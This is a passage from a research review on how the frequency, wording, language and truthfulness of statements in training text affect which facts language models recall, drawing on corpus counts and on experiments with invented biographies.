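Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured how many facts a baseline gets right if it ignores what sentences mean and picks the candidate answer that appears in the most documents with the subject. They counted documents in the Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes, and took the facts from LAMA, the test that Petroni and colleagues built.

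The baseline got about 60 percent of the facts right when the candidates were limited to answers that are correct for some subject of the same relation. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, did about as well under the same restriction. The result supports Petroni and colleagues' warning that a model can score well by learning only which names occur together.

In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, the model said Tim Mitchell was born in London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. It also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 documents) instead of Nokia (1,744). This kind of association leaves the other 62 percent of errors unexplained.

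The percentage was far higher for some facts. Kang and Choi grouped facts by the share of the subject's documents that also contain the correct answer. In the group where this share was closest to zero, the wrong answer had a higher count than the correct one in 95 percent of errors. Much of that is arithmetic, because almost any wrong answer will have a higher count when so few of the subject's documents contain the correct one. The share is also a relative measure of frequency, so an obscure person's birthplace can score highly with only five documents if all five mention it.

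Kang and Choi then fine-tuned the models on 70 percent of the facts. The models still did worse on pairs that were rare in the Pile, even on the facts they had just trained on. Leaving the most strongly associated pairs out of the fine-tuning data helped GPT-J learn the rare facts that remained in the data, but made little difference to rare facts outside it.

### Separating three shortcuts without retraining

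In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tried to establish which associations models use. They studied 32 models from the BERT family, without new training runs.

They started with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. The graph identifies the confounders, which are quantities that could make two others rise together even if neither affects the other. If Z is the confounder, the effect of X on a prediction Y follows from

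P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here do(X) means that somebody sets X, as in an experiment, instead of just observing it. The formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages the results, weighted by how common each value of Z is.

The researchers used this method to estimate three effects:

- **Memorised wording:** the exact sentence appeared in the training text.
- **Pattern and answer:** the answer is the one that most often follows the phrase, such as "was born in", whoever the subject is.
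- **Subject and answer:** the answer is the one that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the phrase.

The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model predicts an answer when the condition holds.

| Model | Memorised wording | Pattern and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained versions of BERT-base (average) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
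| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The pattern-and-answer effect is a form of base-rate guessing. The subject-and-answer effect involves something the model has learned about the subject, but not necessarily the fact being asked for. To test for it, the researchers included phrases for which the usual answer is probably wrong, such as "is located next to the border with" instead of "is located in". A model that responds to the subject alone will give the same country for both phrases.

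The averages combine very different results for different kinds of fact. In the 25 versions of BERT-base, the subject-and-answer effect was 57.6 points for capitals and 1.9 for birthplaces. A model that has learned nothing about a person has no association to follow, so the low figure for birthplaces does not show that the models had learned them properly.

All of these estimates depend on the graph. If it omits a confounder, they are biased, and no one can detect the omission from the data. The method also ranks answers by their counts within sentences, so it shows which shortcuts a model takes but not how many statements the model needs to learn a fact.

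### Training on a corpus that researchers can annotate

Counts are more trustworthy when researchers process all of a smaller corpus, usually Wikipedia, and train their own models on it.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of it. For each fact, they counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, allowing for aliases, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 26 to 33 percent on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and from 79 to 89 percent on facts with more. The overall scores imply that only about 3 percent of the questions were about the more frequent facts.

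They also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer, where x is the number of sentences:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A larger α means the model gains more from each repetition. α was 0.120 for the best of the eight, a Llama-type network with 360 million parameters. For that model, the curve gives 12 percent at zero sentences, 19 percent at one, 34 percent at ten and 62 percent at a thousand. The 12 percent at zero reflects guesses and statements that the count missed.

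The formula always produces a smooth curve, so it could not have shown a sudden jump in accuracy after one sentence stating a fact. It also underestimates accuracy on the most frequent facts, where the model's measured accuracy was 85 percent. But both the curve and the raw scores keep rising long after the first statement, whereas the memorising algorithm's accuracy would not.

A search for names misses sentences such as "He was born there", and it confuses different things that share a name. To address both problems, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated English Wikipedia with the entity behind each mention. They combined the site's own links, an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and phrases like "the team" refer to. The annotations distinguish, for example, Buffalo the football team from Buffalo the city. When the researchers searched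 these annotations, more than 97 percent of the passages returned concerned the right entity, even when the search returned many. When they instead searched for every known alias, ignoring capital letters, that share fell as low as 27 percent.

The same team trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about entities ranging from obscure to famous. The best accuracy was 7.4 percent overall and 66 percent on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the text. Accuracy also correlated more closely with the number of passages containing both than with Wikipedia page views, which suggests that studies measuring popularity by page views make the link between frequency and accuracy harder to see.

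The two Wikipedia projects got conflicting results on model size. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on rarer facts, while small models sometimes matched them on frequent ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that extra size helped with pairs that share at least 100 passages and did little for the rest. The difference may come from the tests, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a slight preference for the right option, whereas PopQA requires it to produce the name itself. All of these models are small, so neither result shows what happens at hundreds of billions of parameters.

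### Frequent facts that a model forgets

Gottesman and colleagues knew which passages a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on at each step, so they could track facts during training. They tested the model every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong on one test and right on the next, and as forgotten if the opposite happened.

The model learned more of the frequent facts but also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2 percent of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times, and learned 8 percent of those that had appeared between one and ten times. It probably forgot more of the frequent facts partly because it had learned more of them, and a model can forget only what it has learned. For some facts, a small change in the parameters may also be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

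Even so, the results count against the strong form of the frequency account, in which two facts with equal counts are equally likely to be answered correctly. The model learned some kinds of fact earlier than others. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, those the model got right also had more passages that named both entities explicitly, instead of using "he" or a description. This is a correlation, and the researchers suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing the indirect mentions with names.

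When a prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome," the model was also more likely to repeat it if the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training.

### Rewriting a stretch of training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise version of the deletion experiment. They used the versions of OLMo 2, an open model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its developers published the training text in the order the model processed it, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers could therefore return to an early checkpoint, change the next batch of documents and repeat that part of the training.

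They chose facts that the model first got right at the end of a batch and continued to get right later. Then they removed every document in the batch that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and put unrelated documents in their place. This affected 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation.

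Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer suppressed the learning completely, but this was a much larger change, covering 17 to 44 percent of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the loss was specific to the chosen facts. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment did not include this comparison with other facts.

The researchers also took facts that the model had learned in the following batch and moved the documents that mention both entities into the earlier batch. The model then got more of these facts right sooner, but not all of them.

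Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that adding relevant documents does not guarantee learning and removing them does not always prevent it. This is weaker evidence against the frequency account than it may seem, because the model had already processed earlier batches, which the researchers left unchanged and which may have stated the same facts. A search for two names can also miss relevant documents, and a model may combine information from several documents. The experiment measures the effect of a few hundred steps early in training, not the effect of a fact's total count. It shows that documents mentioning both entities help to cause learning but are not the only cause.

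The same approach worked on exam-style questions that can't be reduced to a pair of names. For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that a keyword search ranked highest. This cut the smaller model's accuracy on recently learned items from 89.8 to 48.3 percent on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 89.8 to 76.0 percent on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

### A formula for model size and topic frequency

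Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. In *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues tested 38 models, including much larger ones, by asking each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million publications in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32.

The models produced 8,913 references. A service called SourceVerify compared each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the catalogues. A confirmed field added to the score and a contradicted field reduced it. The researchers multiplied the result by a rating of the reference's relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers in 94.4 percent of ratings, and its only mistakes were failures to confirm real papers. Matthew Smith, the lead author,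 co-founded the service, so the other four authors ran that check.

For the main analysis, Smith and colleagues used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log P + 0.46 log S − 5.19)

where the logarithms are to base 10 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. S is the number of publications on the topic. P is the number of parameters in billions, the unit that makes the results match the measured scores.

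For a model with 405 billion parameters, the first term is 1.48 × 2.61 = 3.86. Climate change has 1.2 million publications, so the second term is 0.46 × 6.09 = 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 from the total leaves 1.47, so the predicted quality is σ(1.47) = 0.81. For the topic with 32 publications, the second term is only 0.69, and the predicted quality is 0.35. The table shows the formula's predictions for three model sizes.

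| Topic | Publications | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 inside the brackets, and a tenfold increase in publications adds 0.46. By this formula, making a model ten times larger compensates for having about 1,650 times fewer publications on a topic.

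Model size alone accounts for 42 percent of the variance in quality, and topic frequency adds 18 percent. These shares depend on which models and topics the researchers chose. With models of similar size, frequency would have accounted for more of the variance.

The remaining 40 percent has other causes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although they have the same number of parameters and answered the same prompts. Differences in training text and training method could plausibly explain the gap, and the formula includes neither. The strong form of the frequency account would need at least a term for the model, and the formula's term for model size is not enough.

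S is also a poor substitute for a fact count, because it measures how much people have published on a topic, not how often the training text mentions a particular paper. A bigger topic makes the task easier too, because a model asked for ten papers on climate change can choose the most famous out of more than a million. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S combines the amount of repetition with the number of different facts available.

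A second analysis comes closer to individual facts because it measures the popularity of each paper, by its citations, rather than the popularity of the whole topic. Citations are only a proxy, but papers that are cited often should also appear often in training text. Larger models recalled less famous papers. Among the references recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

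### Signal, noise and invented references

Smith and colleagues propose that size and frequency combine in this way because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions that stand for different concepts must therefore overlap, so retrieving one concept also picks up some of the others. With N effective dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N.

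In their model, the network recalls a concept if its signal is stronger than this interference:

f^b > 1/√N

Here f is how often the concept appears in training, and b determines how quickly repetition strengthens the signal. If b is 1, recalling a concept that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many effective dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is a product of powers of f and N, so its logarithm is a sum. If N grows as a power of the number of parameters, and f as a power of the number of publications, that sum has the same form as the expression inside σ.

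The researchers describe this as inspired by superposition rather than derived from it. They chose the S-shaped curve for convenience, and other mechanisms could fit the same data. They also did not vary how often anything appeared in training, so their study cannot show that frequency causes recall.

The failures of the smallest models look like base-rate guessing. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B seems to have guessed common surnames, which are plausible for an author but almost useless for identifying a paper. It used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

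Such errors declined gradually as model size increased. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30 percent of the references from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, 63 percent at 70 billion and 72 percent at 405 billion. Many of the other references were to real papers but gave the wrong year, author or journal. A model can therefore hold part of a record and fill in the rest with plausible details.

### The forecast of a quadrillion parameters

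Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models against the logarithm of model size. The points lay close to a straight line. Extending that line to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task, gave a size of more than 10^18 (a quintillion) parameters, though the paper's introduction gives 10^15 (a quadrillion) as its example.

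Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B, while the largest model used to fit the line is only about 300 times the size of the smallest. The estimate also assumes that only size changes, but Kandpal and colleagues suggested that training on the same text for more rounds might help a model memorise rare facts.

Results from later models show how much that assumption matters. Gottesman and colleagues tested two models of about 1 billion parameters from the same developers on PopQA. OLMo-1B answered 10.4 percent of the questions correctly, and the newer OLMo-2-1B answered 13.9 percent. The gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B is much larger.

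The largest model of known size that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as BLOOM-176B. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rarest topic, school dropout prevention in rural areas. Across all 24 topics, however, its scores barely correlated with the number of publications (0.02), because most of the scores were high. The 0.43 is therefore an isolated low score rather than the end of a steady decline.

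The newer formula also gives a smaller estimate of the model size needed. For a score of 0.90 on that rarest topic, Smith and colleagues estimate about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at most one-twentieth of the older estimate of a quadrillion. They do not refute it, because the tasks differ and the newer formula is being extrapolated far beyond the largest model in the fit, which has 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro already scores below the 0.56 that the formula predicts for it on the rarest topic. The 2023 findings that size helps with rare facts and that the gains are slow have held up, but the particular number of parameters has little support.

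## Experiments with invented facts

The facts stated most often on the web also appear in more wordings and alongside more related information, as a famous person's birthplace does compared with an obscure person's. Counting documents does not separate the effect of repetition from these other influences, and the counts are usually estimates. Some researchers therefore invent people and facts, write training text about them and train models on it. They know exactly how many times a model has trained on each statement (its number of exposures), and the model cannot have learned the answers elsewhere. Miao and Kearns used invented biographies to vary the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. Other groups have varied the number of exposures, the wording, the language and the proportion of true statements.

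### One hundred thousand invented people

Much of this work builds on biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created for *Physics of Language Models*. Their dataset has 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, field of study, employer and city of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger comes from Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. A program picked the attributes at random, so knowing a person's university doesn't help predict the employer, and a guess at a date of birth has one chance in 67,200 of being right. Only the city of work is partly predictable, because it depends on the employer and many of the employers have their headquarters in New York.

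Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates for its attribute. The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the model what the questions look like, but the answers about the second half could come only from the biographies.

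| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five biographies in different words, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| One set of sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five biographies in different words and random orders | 96.6 |

The network and the training settings were the same in each case, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training. Repeating the same text more often did not have the same effect. With a single biography per person, a network of 682 million parameters went through the text 1,350 times and learned to predict the start of each attribute in the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning also taught it nearly all the answers about the first half of the people, but it still failed on questions about the second half.

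To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the employer from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers' accuracy was about 2 percent until the token just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100 percent. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences about birth and education instead of to the person's name, and a question about the employer supplies the name without those sentences. The date of birth always came directly after the name in these biographies, and the model answered 33 percent of questions about it correctly, far more than for the other attributes. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all the attributes as soon as the person's name appeared.

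### Equal exposure, unequal accuracy

In these experiments, accuracy ranged from under 10 to over 96 percent, although the amount of training per person stayed about the same. This difference contradicts the strong form of the frequency account.

The account fits the table better if we count only differently worded statements, but it still does not explain two other results. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training text, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent with a single biography per person. Varying the biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved accuracy for people who still had only one. In both experiments, only the text about people outside the test changed.

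These two results also suggest that uniform wording harms real models less than one would expect from the figure of 9.7 percent, because the web contains many questions with answers and much varied text about famous people. But because wording matters, corpus studies are harder to interpret. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents, so the rise in accuracy they found between ten and ten thousand documents probably reflects both more exposures and more wordings.

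Varying the wording of a fact can also slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) used 100 pairs of tokens to stand for facts and placed them in sequences from ten templates. They varied how many templates contained each fact, then tested the fact in the remaining ones. The more templates a fact appeared in, the longer the network generally took to learn it in those same templates. But when a fact appeared in very few templates, the network sometimes never learned to produce it in a new one, however long the training lasted. Medium variety gave the best results in short training runs, and high variety gave the best results in long ones.

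### How many facts fit in a network

A model needs both exposure to a fact and space to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured that space in bits in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so a value picked from *n* equally likely ones takes log₂ *n* bits. A birthplace picked from 200 cities takes 7.6 bits and a date of birth takes 16.0. Adding the university, field of study, employer and pronoun brings the total to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The city of work adds no bits because the employer determines it.

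The researchers used how well a network predicted these values to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. They trained networks with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth and width, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter.

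A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store about 14 billion bits after 1,000 exposures. That is enough for 294 million people at 47.6 bits each, or 1.8 billion birthplaces at 7.6 bits each. The table gives the same calculation for less favourable conditions, including a corpus with seven tokens of useless text, or "junk", for every useful one.

| Training text | Bits per parameter | People a 7-billion-parameter model could hold |
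|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, with junk | 0.05 | 7 million |
| 100 exposures, with junk, useful text labelled | 0.5 | 74 million |

These numbers are extrapolated from much smaller networks and exclude the space needed to store names. They are also maximums for a network filled to capacity. A network with spare parameters learned nearly everything, so having only 100 exposures puts a fact at a disadvantage mainly when it competes with other material for space.

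Junk makes this competition much harsher, reducing the capacity for useful facts twentyfold when those facts had 100 exposures. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than the 1 bit per parameter that networks reached at 100 exposures without junk. This fits Heinzerling and Inui's finding that a network short of space makes most of its errors on rare items. The last row of the table shows that factors other than frequency also help a fact compete. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", the drop in capacity shrank from twentyfold to twofold, even though they didn't tell the network what the token meant.

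The researchers estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, slightly larger than the model in the example, averaged only 0.32 in Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references. A likely reason is that most scholarly papers get far fewer than 100 exposures in a corpus of mostly other material.

A network can also store facts that it cannot recall. Networks trained 1,000 times on a single biography per person stored almost as many bits per parameter as those trained on varied biographies. But the earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning can extract almost none of what a network learns from such uniform text.

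### Guessing comes before learning

Base-rate guessing and the exposure effect are hard to separate in a finished model, but they can appear one after the other during training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter network (not counting the parameters that represent its vocabulary) on similar biographies. For each person, they held back some sentence templates for testing, so that the network could not predict correctly by repeating a memorised sentence.

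The network first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the best level possible with this information alone, without any knowledge of individuals. During this plateau, additional exposures to a person brought no measurable improvement. The network started to link people with their own attributes only after the plateau.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One possible reason is that a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person. Another is that the network first has to develop a mechanism for recall. Zucchet and colleagues tested the second explanation using attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. When they gave a new network the attention patterns of one that had already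 passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

In those runs every person appeared equally often. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter, but the network then learned the rare people more slowly. The best balance between these effects was a more uneven distribution for larger populations and for shorter training runs. An uneven distribution could increase the total the network learned, even though most people appeared less often. Changing the distribution during training worked better still. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore also depends on how the other facts are distributed.

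As soon as the plateau ended and the network began to learn about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training text. Because the attributes were picked at random, a confident answer about such a person is wrong about as often as a hesitant one, but its probability no longer shows that it is a guess. Fine-tuning the network on new people did not solve the problem, since it quickly damaged what the network had already learned about the old ones.

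### Small gains that fade

In these experiments the biographies are the whole training text, whereas a real model trains on a huge amount of unrelated text between two statements of the same fact. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, therefore inserted invented passages into the ordinary pretraining of OLMo, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One passage describes a government of Mars. The model trained on each passage either once or ten times, with the repetitions 100 steps apart and either identical or reworded. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some reworded them, and others combined information from several sentences.

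Each exposure raised the probability of the right ending within a few dozen steps. Part of that gain then faded before the next exposure, so the model learned by accumulating many small gains. The fading slowed over time, and the model lost roughly as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical copies produced larger gains than reworded ones, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were at a similar level.

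The larger model gained more from each exposure, but longer pretraining did not increase the gain. A model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that longer training helps mainly by exposing the model to more facts more often.

They also propose a "learnability threshold", the longest gap between statements of a fact at which the model can still learn it. If the gap is longer, the gain from one statement disappears before the next arrives, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. On this view, learning depends on how densely a fact occurs in the training text, not on its total count. A thousand statements in a corpus of one trillion tokens would help more than a thousand in a corpus of ten trillion. The threshold would also depend on the training method. When the researchers processed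 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter.

The evidence for the fading is much stronger than the evidence for the threshold. The researchers fitted a straight line against the logarithm of time, and any such line that falls eventually reaches zero. If the fading levels off before then, even widely separated exposures would add up. The researchers acknowledge that the true threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies with the type of fact.

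### Exposures in another language

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as what a fictitious company sells, and controlled how often models encountered each one in varied documents throughout pretraining. In models trained on a single language, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was near chance without any exposure and then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 100 to 1,000 exposures added about as much as going from 10 to 100. Corpus studies had found the same gradual rise, but this experiment counted exposures exactly. It does not show whether the number of exposures or their density matters, because in a training run of fixed length, more exposures also mean shorter gaps between them.

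The main experiment involved two languages. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English and, independently, 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in Arabic. The researchers then fitted

accuracy in English = α + β_E · N_E + β_A · N_A

where N_E and N_A are the numbers of exposures in English and Arabic, α is a constant, and β_E and β_A are the gains per exposure. The ratio β_A/β_E is the value of an Arabic exposure for an English question. They calculated the ratio in the other direction as well and took the average.

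In a model with 360 million parameters, an exposure in the other language helped 0.9 percent as much as one in the language of the question. For a question in English, a thousand Arabic documents helped about as much as nine English ones. For English and Russian the value was 1.9 percent, and it reached 5.9 percent with 7 billion parameters. These figures approximate a logarithmic curve with a straight line, but the error is far too small to change the conclusion that little carries over from one language to the other.

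Facts can fail to carry over between languages even when grammar and culture are the same. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token codes, so that each word had unrelated codes in the two copies. Facts did not carry over between the copies (−2.6 percent, which is zero apart from noise). When the two codes for a word shared half of their embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, the value of an exposure in the other copy rose to 82.7 percent. With real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English one before training raised this value to as much as 12.6 percent.

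A count of how often a fact appears in training text therefore has to specify the language. At least for models like these, a fact that appears only in Arabic text is almost unknown when the question is in English. Much larger models may share more between languages, since sharing improved from 360 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Reciting a fact and using it

A model can also state a fact correctly and still fail to answer questions that depend on it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to finished Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The models trained on either the same statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences of the fact.

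The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only the right answer, in this case that the cold would melt the vessel. Lenient grading also accepted replies that stated the melting point without answering the question. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

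Extending the repetition to 192 training steps did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. The varied examples reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points even when all 24 only required the model to recall or reword the fact, so they did not help merely by giving it practice in using the fact.

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1 percent of the questions correctly when all the facts were taught through repeated statements, and 46 percent when they were taught through varied examples. A further experiment varied the training format of an original fact separately from that of ten later facts. Using varied examples for the later facts improved retention of the original by 37.6 points, while the format of the original made no clear difference. Repetitive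 training on one fact can therefore mainly harm the model's recall of other facts.

Even then, the model retained much of what it had learned. In the repeated-statement condition, when the model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact had typically kept 69 percent of its gain in log-probability. The model was fine-tuned on one fact at a time, which disturbs a model more than pretraining on mixed text does, so pretraining may not cause forgetting on the same scale.

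### True and false statements in known proportions

The experiments so far use only true statements, or at least statements that do not contradict one another. A more direct test of the frequency account is to mix true and false versions of the same information in known proportions and check which version the model is more likely to produce.

When the false versions are consistent with each other, models favour whichever version is more common. In Krestnikov's mathematical text, where errors followed a single false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 percent of cases when 60 percent of the solutions were false, and in 90 percent of cases when 80 percent were false. Krestnikov also tested facts by copying Wikipedia paragraphs and consistently swapping names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts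 of real and altered text, networks with up to 86 million parameters preferred the real version of new paragraphs in 46 to 49 percent of cases, so they showed no tendency to favour the truth when both versions were equally common.

The result changes when each error is different. The next table shows the share of probability that a network with 86 million parameters assigned to the correct solution, among all the solutions compared, when the training text had one, two or four random errors per problem.

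| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share expected from frequency (percent) | Share the network gave (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 |

A model can answer correctly even when most of the relevant statements in its training text are false, partly because the false ones may disagree with each other. Suppose two documents give Dante's birthplace as Florence and eight others name eight different cities. Only a fifth of the statements are true, but Florence is still the most common answer, so greedy decoding would produce it. One widespread mistake is therefore more harmful than many scattered ones. In Krestnikov's text, the correct solution appeared exactly as often as each wrong one, so it had no such lead. It was still favored more than its frequency would predict, but this advantage may not extend to facts such as birthplaces.

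The correct solution lost its advantage when the errors were predictable. In networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, its share was between 54.5 and 56.8 percent when the errors were random. Its share was only 43.1 to 44.7 percent when the error depended on a digit in the problem, so that a network could learn which mistake to expect. The share expected from frequency was about 50 percent in both cases. Even with predictable errors, the correct solution remained more probable than the wrong one that the rule produced.

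### When the source outweighs the count

A language model can favor one of two contradictory claims even when both appear equally often in its training text. The contradictory biographies in *Formality is Favored* described 1,000 invented people. For each person, five biographies in one style gave one set of attributes, and five in another style gave a different set. After fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the version from a novel in 63.9 percent of test statements. The preference was strongest for dates of birth, at 80.1 percent. The model also preferred text with correct spelling to text with poor spelling 59.5 percent of the time, but showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the preference was not caused by test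 sentences that resembled news.

The proposed explanation is that newspapers, unlike novels, tend to agree with other text in the pretraining data. To test it, the researchers attributed biographies to made-up newspapers. For some people, nine further biographies supported the version from one group of newspapers and only one supported the rival version. For other people, there was one biography from each group, and the model preferred the version from the group that had agreed with the majority about the first set of people. When novels had the support of nine biographies and newspapers of one, the model came to favour novels, reversing its original preference. The frequency of agreeing statements still mattered, but those statements were about other people.

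Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect with meaningless labels. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers that used only the aliases. The training text also contained definitions stating which alias belonged to whom. Definitions that began with one random string always agreed with the answers, and those that began with another never did.

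In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without questions. All the definitions were correct, and both strings were equally common. The model still answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions began with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent, and it was larger when the string had been a more dependable sign of truth in the first stage. Among the models tested, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

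Reliability does not fully explain the results. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a string that was new to the model worked better than those with the reliable string. They could not explain this, although the reliable string did work better when they combined the two training stages.

Reliability can also carry over from one kind of statement to another. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), researchers trained a small network on equations written by imaginary agents, some more truthful than others, then tested it on agents whose equations it had seen for only some of the arithmetic operations. When the training text contained a truthful persona, meaning a group of agents who all tended to be right, the probability of the correct answer rose with the agent's truthfulness. Without such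 a group, the results varied widely.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on prompts containing contradictory claims from different types of source. The models favoured some types over others, but repeating the less favoured source's claim could reverse their choice, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably prevent this. Because the models read the repeated claims in a prompt rather than learning them in training, this is only indirect evidence about pretraining. It does suggest one way copies of a single false report could outweigh a better source.

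## The errors that frequency produces

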